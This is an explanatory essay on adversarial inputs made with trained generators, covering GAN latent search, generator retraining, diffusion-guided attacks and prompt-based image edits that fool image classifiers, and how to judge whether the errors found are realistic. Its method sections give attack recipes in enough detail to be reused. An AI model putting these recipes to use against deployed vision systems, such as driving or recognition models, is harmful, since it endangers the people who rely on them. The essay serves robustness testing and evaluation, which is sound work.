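# Are adversarial inputs from a trained generator realistic, and how can one tell?

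## What a generated adversarial input is, and what makes one realistic

In machine learning, an adversarial input is one that somebody has picked because a particular model, called the target model, gets it wrong. The target might be a classifier that labels photographs, the vision system of a self-driving car, a program that scores loan applications or a chatbot. Developers look for adversarial inputs to fix faults before release, and attackers look for them to exploit those faults. Since the late 2010s, both have been able to search with a generator, a model trained on real data that produces new inputs of the same kind, such as faces of people who don't exist, streets that aren't real or messages that no user sent. A generator can supply far more test inputs than any dataset holds. But generators make mistakes too, and if the target model mislabels a garbled picture, it is unclear what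 anyone has learned about the target.

### Small changes and unrestricted examples

For years most research dealt with very small changes to real inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces this focus to a result by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who took images that a classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixel values by amounts a person typically cannot see, and got a different label. Later work measured the size of the change with a norm, which reduces all the pixel differences to one distance. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l0 norm is the number of pixels changed. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an input x within a fixed distance ε of some real image x′, where x and x′ have the same true label and the target model classifies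 x′ correctly but x incorrectly.

The distance limit means nobody has to look at x to label it, because x′ already has a label and a close enough copy of a cat is still a cat. The limit is much less useful as a description of what could go wrong in practice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that rotating an image, or trying inputs that seem likely to fail, also finds errors.

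Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the distance limit. Let f be the target model, and let o be an oracle, in practice a panel of people, that gives the correct label for every image in a set O of legitimate images. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). This definition includes every perturbation-based example. But if x is not a near copy of an image whose label is known, it can't take its label from that image, so a person has to look at x and say what it shows.

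The difference is easy to see in one of their experiments. The target was a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee: changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues made new digits from scratch and kept only those that the classifier got wrong. Human raters confirmed that 88.8% of these did show the intended digit. The guarantee still holds, but it covers a different set of inputs. (Nor is 88.8% an error rate. All the images were errors by construction, and the figure is the share of them with the right label.)

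Researchers do not agree on what belongs in O, so two papers that count "unrestricted adversarial examples" may be counting different things. Song and colleagues took O to be all images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, include anything whose class people can recognise, even if it looks unrealistic. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) is stricter and requires x to be a draw from the distribution of real inputs with its label. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, criticise this lack of precision and offer their own definition, which excludes images made from scratch.

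The wide reading is more useful here because it requires realism to be shown rather than assumed. An input is legitimate if people recognise it as an input with a definite correct answer, but a legitimate input may not be realistic.

### What a generator learns from real data

Real inputs come from a particular source, such as the cameras on a certain fleet of cars or the customers of a certain bank. The data distribution describes how often each possible input comes from that source. Most possible inputs never occur. An image made of random pixel values is static, for example, and one could generate such images for a lifetime without producing a face. Researchers therefore commonly assume that real data fill only a thin region of the space of all inputs, called the data manifold. A generator has to learn where that region is from examples alone.

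A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator learns to correct the errors it detects, and training continues until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives a label, such as "7", and learns to produce images of that class. GANs can suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator's images cover only a narrow part of the data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes mode collapse as one reason GANs are hard to train.

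A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to a real image, a little at a time, until almost nothing of the image remains. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Many diffusion models also accept a text prompt, which steers the process towards, say, a pizza or a teddy bear.

A language model learns from text how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a passage. It writes by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities and adding it to the passage. Most chatbots get further training that rewards helpful and polite answers, which moves their writing away from the text they first learned from. As a result, a chatbot playing a user may not write much like a real one.

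GANs and diffusion models start from random numbers, called the latent code, and with fixed settings the same code always gives the same image. The code can be much smaller than the image. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the GAN that Maryam and colleagues used had a code of 128 numbers, while the target model's input was about 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Small changes to the code tend to alter properties such as pose, style or colour, which makes the code convenient to search. Language models have no latent code of quite this kind, so searches usually vary the prompt or the sampling. Steering means altering a generator's sampling or training so that more of its products make the target model fail. A generator artefact is a product that is unrealistic because the generator itself made an error.

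### Four questions about one image

Suppose a search returns an image that the target model gets wrong. Papers often ask whether it is "natural" or "valid", and these words run together four questions:

- Is the correct answer clear?
- Does the image look unaltered?
- Could it be a draw from the stated data distribution?
- Could it occur in the target model's actual use?

Three hypothetical pictures of stop signs show how the answers can differ. The first shows a sign with its letters in an odd font. The second is an ordinary photograph covered with visible noise computed to cause an error. The third looks perfect, except that the road behind the sign runs through a house.

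| | Clear answer? | Looks unaltered? | Possible draw from road photographs? | Could occur in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd font | Yes | Yes | Depends on which roads | Yes, for example in a private car park |
| Visible noise | Yes | No | No | Only if someone can alter the image between camera and model |
| Impossible road | Yes for "is there a stop sign?", no for "where should the car go?" | Yes, at a glance | No | No |

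Whether the answer is clear depends on the task, as the impossible road shows, and on how many people have to agree. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which an image counts only if every human judge calls it obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five raters, who could choose "N/A" for images that were not legitimate. The five raters were unanimous on only about half of the images, so the contest's rule would have excluded many of the study's successes.

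People can read a generated image correctly and still tell that it is synthetic. In the digit experiment, Song and colleagues paired each generated image with a real one and asked people to pick out the synthetic one. People chose correctly 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though 88.8% of the generated images had been read as the right digit. Ordinary perturbations, made large enough to succeed about as often, were easier to spot, and people chose correctly 87.6% of the time. Song and colleagues define their examples by how realistic they look, but their headline success rate measures whether people can read them.

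"Unaltered" also needs a point of comparison. In the definition by Fazlija and colleagues, people rate how modified an image looks, and the average rating for altered images must be close to the average for originals from the same source. The originals can be poor photographs. Many ImageNet pictures are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, and an altered picture with the same flaws passes as unaltered.

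An input can look clean without being a possible draw from the data distribution. If a 25-year-old reports 30 years of employment on a loan application, each field looks normal but the combination is odd, as with the road through the house. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it could pass as a sample from a distribution P that represents the process behind the data, though turning that definition into a reliable score is harder. A small grey picture of a handwritten 4 is realistic if P is the distribution of handwritten digits and unrealistic if P is the distribution of natural photographs. A claim that an input is realistic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution, and "real images" is rarely precise enough. For example, the odd font may never appear in photographs of public roads in a country that prescribes the lettering,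 but it may appear now and then once photographs of private land are included.

An input can occur in actual use but fail the other criteria for realism, or meet them but not occur in use. Gilmer and colleagues list situations that self-driving cars have to handle anyway, including stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians in shirts with road signs printed on them. Both are plausible, meaning that they can occur in the target model's use, often or rarely, but a training set may contain neither. The shirt also has no clear answer until someone decides whether the model should report every stop sign or only those that a driver must obey.

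### Which errors count

These questions are worth keeping apart because people use adversarial inputs to judge how risky a model is. The target's error rate in use is the probability that an input drawn from its actual use satisfies f(x) ≠ o(x). An input that can't occur adds nothing to that probability, however badly the target handles it, and the target can't be wrong about an image that has no correct answer.

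For this reason, the number of errors a search reports can be far too high. Maryam and colleagues searched the latent codes of three types of generator for images that classifiers got wrong, then had two people judge each image. An image counted as valid if both raters recognised it as belonging to the task. In one test, a diffusion model generated pictures of house numbers, and the search reported an error for all 95 of its starting images. The raters agreed that 22 of the resulting pictures showed a digit, but only 4 of those showed the digit the generator was supposed to draw. In the other 18, the classifier's "wrong" answer may have been right. Because both raters had to agree, 4 is probably too low. The same type of generator did much better with pictures of pizza, where all 73 reported errors were valid and 63 kept the intended label. Across all the tests, the valid share ranged from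 23% to 100%, depending on the dataset, the generator and the size of the search steps. The raters did not have to judge whether even a valid image could pass for a real photograph, or whether a deployed system would ever receive it.

Inputs that pass all these tests can still differ enormously in how often they occur. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) borrow a term from software engineering, the operational profile, which is a probability distribution over all inputs that describes how people will use the system. They cite a 1984 study by E. N. Adams, which found that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would each take 5,000 years of normal running to show up. They argue that it would be unwise to devote all testing to such bugs, or to adversarial inputs that are realistic but very rare. The training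 data may be a poor guide to frequency, because developers often collect roughly equal amounts of each category so that the model learns all of them. A generator trained on such data will reproduce that balance, so it may produce realistic pictures of a rare animal far more often than cameras will capture one.

This argument works for accidents but is much weaker against an attacker, who can present the 5,000-year case on the first day and repeat it. Zhao and colleagues accept this and exclude malicious inputs, arguing that attackers' behaviour is hard to describe with a distribution. Ian Goodfellow, in his own passage in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that test conditions should approximate real ones, including attackers. He compares image classifiers that trade ordinary accuracy against resistance to small perturbations. One hardened model was a better choice than an undefended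 one only if attackers using one particular perturbation method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

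## How generators are searched and steered towards a model's errors

A good target model handles most of a trained generator's samples correctly, so finding errors requires a search. Some methods only select from the generator's samples. Others search its latent codes, retrain it, or steer its sampling at every step. Methods that interfere more with the generator generally find errors faster, but they preserve less of the original behavior that keeps its samples realistic.

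### Sampling and keeping the failures

The simplest method samples from the generator without modifying it. It picks a label, such as "4", draws a random latent code, generates an image, and keeps the image if the target model classifies it as anything other than 4. The search never alters an image, so each image's realism depends entirely on the generator.

The search can still raise the proportion of wrongly labelled images. As with the house numbers described earlier, a generator given the label 4 will occasionally draw a 9, and the target's correct answer then counts as an error. These mistakes may be rare among all samples but common among those the search keeps, because a good target classifies almost all the others correctly. Song and colleagues argue in an appendix, under strong assumptions, that the target is still at fault more often than the generator. Dunn and colleagues tested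 an ordinary GAN against a certified digit classifier, which has a mathematical guarantee against small changes, and found that people saw the intended digit in 66% of the images counted as errors.

Sampling is also slow. The best digit classifiers of the time misclassified about 0.2% of real test images. At that rate, a search needs about 500 samples per error, and far more to find a particular error, such as a 4 that the target classifies as a 7.

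### Searching latent codes

A search can also use the results of earlier attempts to choose which latent codes to try next, instead of drawing them blindly. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) find a latent code for a real input, try nearby codes, turn each into a new input with a GAN, and check whether the target's answer changes. The method treats the target as a black box, using its answers but not its internal workings. They applied it to image classification, machine translation and textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

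Unlike perturbation attacks, which make small changes to a real image's pixels, this method makes small changes to its latent code. Such a change may thicken a stroke or turn a face, which alters many pixels at once, but the generator is meant to keep the result natural. Keeping the change small is meant to preserve the label, since codes close to that of a 4 should also produce 4s.

Song and colleagues do without the real input. Their search starts from a random code z⁰ and two labels, the one the image should really have (say 4) and the one the target should give it (say 9). The generator turns a code z into an image g(z, 4). Gradient descent then adjusts z repeatedly, each time in the direction that lowers a loss L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights:

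- L₀ = −log f(9 | g(z, 4)) is small when the target f is confident that the image is a 9.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) is zero while each of the m numbers in the code stays within ε of its starting value, and grows once any of them goes further.
- L₂ = −log c(4 | g(z, 4)) is small when a second classifier c is confident that the image is a 4.

The second classifier, c, is part of the type of GAN that Song and colleagues chose, and is trained alongside the generator. They hypothesised that its mistakes are mostly unrelated to the target's. If so, an image that c confidently classifies as a 4 probably is one, even if the target classifies it as a 9. They included L₁ for variety, because without it every search might end at the same image. It also keeps z near a code that the generator could have drawn at random. None of the three terms uses the GAN's discriminator, so the loss does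 not directly reward an image for looking real.

The 88.8% and 78.2% reported earlier are for a certified digit classifier by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Song and colleagues ran the same human tests on a second certified classifier, by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues. The labelling test used 1,000 generated images per digit for each classifier. Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows of the table.

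| | Raghunathan classifier | Wong–Kolter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on errors from small changes | 35.0% | 5.8% |
| Generated images that kept the intended label | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| The same, for the digit 1 only | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| People picked out the generated image | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| People picked out the large perturbation | 92.9% | 87.6% |

The generator did much worse on the digit 1 than on average. Only about half of its images of a 1 kept their label, compared with at least 80% for every other digit, perhaps because a small addition can turn a single stroke into something else. Careless raters can't explain this, since the same procedure gave the right label for 99.6% of real digits. Anyone using these images to study how the classifiers handle 1s would largely have been studying the generator's mistakes.

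The images that did keep their labels were generally readable. In a further test, Song and colleagues attacked a network hardened by training on perturbed images. They discarded the images with wrong labels and gave the rest to other classifiers. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly. The search had found weaknesses specific to the attacked network, which suggests that bad handwriting was not the main cause of its errors.

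### What the search costs

People spotted the generated digits about three times in four, but they might have spotted the GAN's ordinary samples just as easily. To tell whether steering made the digits easier to spot, one has to show people unsteered samples from the same generator. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) did this with StyleGAN, a GAN with two sets of internal controls. The style variables set the larger features, and the noise variables set small random details. In a model of bedrooms, for example, the style variables control the camera's viewpoint, the furniture, and the colours and materials.

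Their search starts with a sampled image or a real photograph. For a photograph, it first finds the variables that best reproduce it. The search then changes the style or noise variables in small steps to raise the probability of the class that the target initially rated least likely. It stops as soon as the target misclassifies the image, on average after four to seven steps. The method does not limit how far the pixels may change, so it relies on the generator and the early stop to keep the image realistic.

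Raters judged 2,400 images of each kind, with three raters per image. They called 74.7% of the unsteered samples real, compared with 74.3% of the adversarial images made by changing noise and 70.8% of those made by changing style. With groups of this size, the 0.4-point gap could easily be chance, but the 3.9-point gap probably isn't. Most of the images that looked fake did so because of StyleGAN's own flaws. In a separate labelling test, 99.2% of the adversarial images kept their label.

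This is the most useful of the early GAN studies for judging a search, but it was an easy test. The targets were ordinary classifiers without special defences, and one of them misclassified 12.3% of its real test images, so the search never had to go far to find errors. Poursaeed and colleagues report no score for real photographs in the same test. People call some real photographs fake, so it is hard to say how far 74.7% is from the score that real photographs would get. The raters saw indoor and outdoor scenes, cars and cats, but no faces. When the task was to classify faces as male or female, the search sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, which changed the features a person would use to decide the label.

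Poursaeed and colleagues argue that their images are closer to real data than those of Song and colleagues. They say that forcing two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality, and that a small change in an ordinary latent code can change the image a lot. As indirect evidence, they trained classifiers on each kind of image. Training on their own images raised accuracy on real test images by about half a percentage point, while training on images from the earlier method lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points. These results fit their account, but the two tests mostly used different datasets and the generators differed in quality, so the search may not explain the difference.

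### Retraining the generator

A latent search leaves the generator fixed, which gives defenders something to learn. If they train the target on enough of the images that the search finds, the search stops working. Dunn and colleagues therefore retrain the generator itself. They start with a trained conditional GAN and keep its usual loss, which rewards images that the discriminator takes for real. They then add a second loss. If f_c(x) is the target's score for class c and y is the intended label, the added loss is

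f_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of f_c(x),

which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. The generator learns to make this lead small and then negative. The discriminator, which goes on training with real images, has to preserve realism.

The two losses conflict. Dunn and colleagues compared the directions in which each loss would change the generator. When they trained a GAN on both losses from the start, these directions became almost exactly opposite. The conflict was much milder when they first trained the GAN on realism alone. They also changed how the losses combine, so that an image earns little extra reward once the target gets it wrong.

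Even then, the share of images that fooled the target rose to almost 100% while the images became noticeably unrealistic. So they added an "attack rate", the probability that a training step uses the fooling loss. They set it to 0.1 for the digits, so about nine in ten steps trained only for realism.

The human tests again used the Wong–Kolter classifier. Of the images that fooled it, 80% showed the intended digit, up from 66% for the same GAN before retraining. The figure probably rose because retraining for errors produced many more real classifier errors, so the generator's own mistakes made up a smaller share.

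In the realism test, people saw ten digits, nine real and one generated, and were asked which was generated. If the fake were perfect, they could only guess and would miss it 90% of the time. They missed the retrained generator's images 50% of the time and images that fooled the target without any retraining 53% of the time, so retraining made the fakes only slightly easier to spot. As with StyleGAN, most of the shortfall from 90% came from the generator itself. The choice of target mattered more than retraining. Against an ordinary classifier with no guarantee, 90% of the images kept their label and 60% went undetected, so a stronger target seems to force the generator further from real data.

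The method was much less convincing on photographs. Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, then one of the best generators for ImageNet, to produce images that a classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class. Its Inception Score, an automatic measure of how clear and varied the images are, typically fell from 70 to 12. They speculate that longer training would recover some of the loss. The human tests covered only digits, not these images.

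The advantage of retraining the generator is that it can keep fooling a classifier that is being trained to resist it. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on 80,000 of the generated images and then retrained the generator against the improved classifier. In the first few rounds, more than 80% of the generator's images came to fool the classifier, and the generator was still succeeding 30 rounds later. The same defence quickly stopped Song and colleagues' latent search.

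*AT-GAN* describes another way to retrain a generator. The method first trains an ordinary GAN, then copies its generator and trains the copy to fool the target, without a discriminator. Realism is preserved only by a penalty that grows with the pixel distance between the copy's and the original's outputs for the same latent code. In one timing test, the finished copy needed 0.2 seconds, while the latent search needed two and a half minutes.

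The paper also offers a proof that the copy's images follow the distribution of real data if the original generator matches that data perfectly and the distance between the two generators' outputs shrinks to zero. But if the outputs were identical, the copy would fool the target only as often as the original does. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that a copy changed enough to be useful still produces realistic images. The paper reports that 89% to 99.9% of the copy's images fooled the targets, and it illustrates their realism with samples. Dunn and colleagues object that such rates assume every image keeps its label, which they consider unlikely.

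### The distribution that diffusion attacks aim for

These GAN results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small pictures and from generators that later models have surpassed. A figure such as 50% undetected is therefore a poor guide to what people would notice today. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which applies the idea to laser-scanner data, explains that later work moved to diffusion models because they produce better images than GANs.

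A diffusion model builds an image in many steps, and an attack can push on each of them. To see where the pushes should lead, it helps to ask what collection of images one would like to end up with. Let p(x) be the distribution of images that the unsteered model produces for the intended label. Let f_w(x) be the probability that the target gives to a particular wrong answer w. The aim is a new distribution q whose images make the target answer w, but which stays as close to p as it can. One way to write this is to choose the q that maximises

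s · E_q[log f_w(x)] − KL(q‖p).

Here E_q is the average over images drawn from q, and s ≥ 0 is the weight given to fooling the target. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q concentrates on images that p rarely produces.

Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into one:

E_q[log( p(x) · f_w(x)^s / q(x) )].

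Now let Z be the total of p(x) · f_w(x)^s over all images. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

q*(x) = p(x) · f_w(x)^s / Z,

and the expression above becomes log Z − KL(q‖q*). Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. So q* is the best choice. It is the tilted distribution, which is the original one reweighted by a power of the target's probability for the wrong answer.

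Suppose image A is ten times as common as image B under p, and the target gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. With s = 0, A stays ten times as common as B. With s = 1, the weights are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for B, so B is nine times as common as A. With s = 3, B is about 73,000 times as common as A.

The factor p(x) should preserve realism. If the unsteered model would never produce an image, p(x) is zero and steering cannot produce it either, however large s is. But a large s can make an image common even if it is very rare under p, whether it is rare because it shows something unusual or because it is a flawed output. Sampling images and keeping only the failures fits the same formula, with f_w(x)^s replaced by 1 for errors and 0 for everything else.

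Nobody can compute Z for images, because it would mean adding up over every possible picture. A diffusion attack avoids this by working with gradients. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Z drops out because it is constant:

∇ log q*(x) = ∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log f_w(x).

The first term on the right is the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable under p. Diffusion models learn to estimate the score at every noise level and follow it as they remove noise. The second term is the direction that increases the target's confidence in the wrong answer, and anyone with access to the target's internals can calculate it. An attacker can add the two terms at each denoising step without retraining the diffusion model.

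The target learned from clean images, but an image halfway through sampling is full of noise. The correct push at that point depends on the average of f_w(x)^s over all the clean images that the noisy one might become. That average takes too much computation, so practical attacks replace it with something easier to compute and only approximate the tilted distribution.

### How the attacks approximate it

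Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, follow the formula most closely. Their method, AdvPP, defines adversarial images as draws from the product of two distributions. The first depends on the target and, with the standard classification loss, is exactly a power of f_w(x). The second replaces p(x) and covers variations of a single original image. For a photograph, they obtain it by fine-tuning a diffusion model on that photograph. For digits, they can instead train the generator on rotated, rescaled or slightly distorted versions of the original, which lets them decide in advance which changes preserve its meaning.

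At each step, AdvPP first estimates the clean image by removing all the predicted noise at once:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Here x_t is the current noisy image, ε(x_t) is the noise that the model predicts in it, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 for an almost clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. The method gives x̂₀ to the target, calculates the gradient g of log f_w, and moves the centre of the next denoising step by (c/T) · Σ · g, where Σ is the variance of the step, T is the number of steps, and c plays the role of s. The method thus uses one guess at the clean image instead of averaging over all possible clean images. Early in denoising, the guess is poor and tends to be a blur unlike anything the target has learned to classify.

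Zhang and colleagues also tried the target's part of the product without the generator. An ordinary digit classifier gave indistinct shapes, while a hardened one gave clear pictures of the wrong digit. So with an ordinary target, nearly all the realism has to come from the generator. A hardened target creates another problem, because the push may turn the image into a real example of the wrong class. When they replaced the generator with a plain pixel distance, their adversarial digits showed traces of both classes.

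ACA (Adversarial Content Attack) and DiffAttack both start from a real photograph. They run the diffusion process in reverse to find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, then change the code until a classifier misclassifies the resulting image. They follow the second term of the gradient formula directly and leave the first to the diffusion model, which should turn the changed code back into a natural picture. This produces one image near the starting point that fools the classifier, but the image is not guaranteed to be a typical draw from the tilted distribution. DiffAttack also tries to preserve the original's structure while disrupting the diffusion model's attention, which links parts of the image to words.

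Methods differ in how much of the original image they preserve. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) compared edited images with their originals using an automatic similarity score on which 1 means identical. In their main comparison, DiffAttack scored 0.75 and ACA scored 0.53.

Other attacks change the pixels and use the diffusion model to correct the result. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes one that perturbs the image in the ordinary way and, after each step, uses a diffusion model to pull it back towards natural images.

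*AdvDiff* (2023) pushes on the sampling process of a conditional diffusion model without retraining it. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, develop this approach further. At each step, their method runs the diffusion model twice, once with the true label and once with no label, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + s_c) · ε(x_t, y) − s_c · ε(x_t).

Removing this noise pulls the image towards the true label y. The method then pushes the result towards the wrong answer by adding σ_t² · s_a · ∇ log f_w, where σ_t² is the variance of the step and s_a plays the role of s. If the user supplies a reference photograph, the method also copies in the regions that matter most for the target to recognise the true class. After a full run, it adjusts the starting noise towards the wrong answer and begins again. The remaining denoising steps and the pull towards y are meant to keep the image natural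 and correctly labelled.

When ScoreAdv steers an image towards a classifier's errors, it takes a shortcut by calculating the gradient on the image while it is still noisy. For systems that match images, such as face recognition, it uses an estimate of the clean image because those systems were trained on clean images, a reason that would seem to apply to classifiers too.

In one experiment, ScoreAdv fooled a standard ImageNet classifier in 97.6% of attempts with access to the classifier's gradients. The same images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. These rates don't measure how the images look to people.

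Pushing a generator harder towards a model's errors finds more of them but generally lowers image quality. *DPAC* (2025) removes the part of the push that lies along the score, which is the direction in which the probability of an image changes fastest. To a first approximation, the remaining push moves the image among equally probable ones instead of towards improbable ones. *NatADiff* (2025) warns that gradients from an ordinary classifier often lead to a good picture with the equivalent of a small pixel perturbation hidden in it. It therefore steers towards the region where the true class and the wrong class meet, aiming to find errors like those that occur naturally. An image from that region may be natural and still have no definite correct answer, so its label needs checking.

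### Searching over instructions

Most of these attacks need gradients, either from the target or from a substitute model that the attacker hopes is similar to it. Two methods from 2026 use only the target's output scores. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) still works inside the denoising process. Song, Go and Jung search over text prompts without changing the image generator.

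Adversarial Scenario Attack starts with a photograph and its correct label. A language model that can also read images proposes three edits, one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to materials or colours. A separate image editor carries out each edit, and the target model classifies the results. Each edit's score is the target's confidence in its most likely wrong answer minus its confidence in the right one, so a positive score means an error. Given the highest-scoring edit, the language model proposes more specific versions of it, while avoiding what the lower-scoring edits had in common. The method also combines edits, and keeps a combination only if it raises the score.

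With at most 100 queries per photograph, the method succeeded on 78% to 98% of photographs across eight ImageNet classifiers. Successful searches took 6 to 14 queries on average. The method does not use gradients to alter the image, so how the image looks depends on how well the editor carries out an ordinary request. The language model must propose edits that sound like normal user requests and do not replace the main object.

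The language model then compares the edited image with the original and rejects it if the subject has changed or the edit looks implausible. Because the same model also proposes the edits, it may approve odd ones. An instruction can also add a second object, which the target may correctly name. Song, Go and Jung found that 0.9% to 6.5% of the instructions mentioned another ImageNet category, and they did not count an answer naming that category as a success.

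This search produces a reusable text instruction as well as an image. The researchers applied the successful instruction for each class, unchanged, to 50 other photographs of the same class. Averaged over eleven classifiers, 42% to 44% of the edited photographs were misclassified, depending on which classifier the instructions came from. These figures seem to include photographs that the classifiers would have got wrong without the edit, which would overstate its effect. Still, when a failure can be described in words, such as a certain object in heavy fog, people can look for it in real photographs.

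## Why most errors found with a well-trained generator should be realistic

The argument for expecting realistic errors is easiest to examine for the simplest search, which draws samples without steering and keeps those that the target gets wrong. The argument's premises are that a well-trained generator seldom produces artefacts and that even a good target sometimes fails on realistic inputs. It seems to follow that most of the failures will be realistic.

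The conclusion doesn't follow without estimates of how common artefacts are and how often the target fails on each kind of input. Suppose one sample in a hundred is an artefact, and the target fails on one realistic input in ten thousand. Both premises are true, but if the target fails on even a tenth of the artefacts, those failures will outnumber the realistic ones by about ten to one.

### Counting the failures

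Let u be the share of the generator's samples that are artefacts. Let e be the target's error rate on realistic samples and h its error rate on artefacts. An "error" is any answer from the target that differs from the label given to the generator. If the label is 4 and the generator produces a clean 9, the image counts as an artefact, because it couldn't have been sampled from pictures of 4s.

A sample is realistic with probability 1 − u, and the target then fails with probability e. Realistic failures therefore make up (1 − u)e of all samples. By the same reasoning, failures on artefacts make up uh. The share of failures that are realistic is

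(1 − u)e / ((1 − u)e + uh).

Suppose 2% of the generator's samples are artefacts (u), and the target fails on 10% of realistic samples (e) and 50% of artefacts (h). Out of 10,000 samples, 9,800 are realistic and 200 are artefacts. The target fails on 980 realistic samples and 100 artefacts, so about 91% of the failures are realistic. If a much better target has e = 0.1% and the generator stays the same, there are still 100 failures on artefacts but only about 10 on realistic samples, so the realistic share drops to about 9%.

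| Target's error rate on realistic inputs (e) | Realistic share of failures if u = 2% | Highest u that keeps the share at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.022% |

(All rows assume h = 50%.)

A more accurate target requires a generator that produces fewer artefacts. The ratio of realistic failures to artefact failures is (1 − u)/u × e/h, so if the target's error rate falls tenfold, the artefact rate must also fall roughly tenfold to keep the same share of realistic failures. This is a problem because the people who most need a search often have a target that rarely fails on ordinary test data. If a digit classifier has an error rate of 0.2% and 90% of the failures found are to be realistic, no more than about one sample in 2,250 can be an artefact.

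Improving the target can also raise h, because a perfect classifier is counted as wrong on every clean 9 drawn for the label 4. This probably helps explain the 66% that Dunn and colleagues measured for an ordinary GAN. The target was a Wong–Kolter classifier, and Song and colleagues report that theirs labelled 98.2% of real digits correctly. If e is 1.8% and h is 100%, the formula gives 66% when u is about 0.9%. A GAN that draws the wrong digit about once in 110 attempts would therefore be enough to explain why a third of the apparent errors weren't real ones. This estimate is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of the classifier, and its error rate may differ between generated and real digits.

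That last caveat applies generally. In the formula, e is the error rate on the realistic inputs that the generator produces. A GAN with mode collapse may leave out the unusual cases on which the target fails. Its samples could look excellent, but e would be lower than the error rate on real data, and the few artefacts would make up a larger share of the failures.

### A bound that does without h

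We usually don't know h, but we can bound the share of artefacts among failures without it. Let r be the total failure rate, which a tester can measure by counting. Failures on artefacts can't be more common than artefacts, so artefacts make up at most u/r of the failures.

In the first example, r is 10.8% and the upper bound on the share of failures that are artefacts is 18.5%. The true share was 9%. In the second, r is 1.1% and the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the share.

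To apply the bound, a tester needs an estimate of u, which can require people to inspect many random, unfiltered samples. Suppose the target fails on 0.2% of samples and the tester will accept up to 10% of those failures being artefacts. The bound then requires u to be at most 0.02%. If people inspect N samples and find no artefacts, they can be about 95% confident that u is below 3/N, so they would have to inspect 15,000 samples. Inspecting a hundred of the failures to estimate the share of artefacts directly would take much less work. The bound is therefore mainly useful when failures are common, or when somebody has already measured the generator for another purpose.

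Filtering also changes the distribution by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let p again be the generator's distribution and q the distribution of the samples that the search keeps. For every failure x, q(x) = p(x)/r, and for everything else q(x) = 0. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is thus 1/r wherever q is positive, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, which averages the logarithm of that ratio, is

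KL(q‖p) = −log r.

With natural logarithms, this divergence is 2.3 for a failure rate of 10% and 6.9 for a rate of 0.1%. No other distribution made up entirely of failures has a smaller divergence from p than the one produced by sampling and filtering.

But p is the generator's distribution, and realism is a matter of the data distribution P. For P the corresponding formula is

KL(q‖P) = −log r + E_q[log(p(x)/P(x))].

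The new term measures how much more often the generator produces the kept inputs than the real source does. It is infinite if any possible failure has zero probability under P. Because the term averages over failures only, it can be large even when the generator is very close to the data on average over all inputs. All of this assumes that the kept inputs are random draws, which they are not once a search optimises them.

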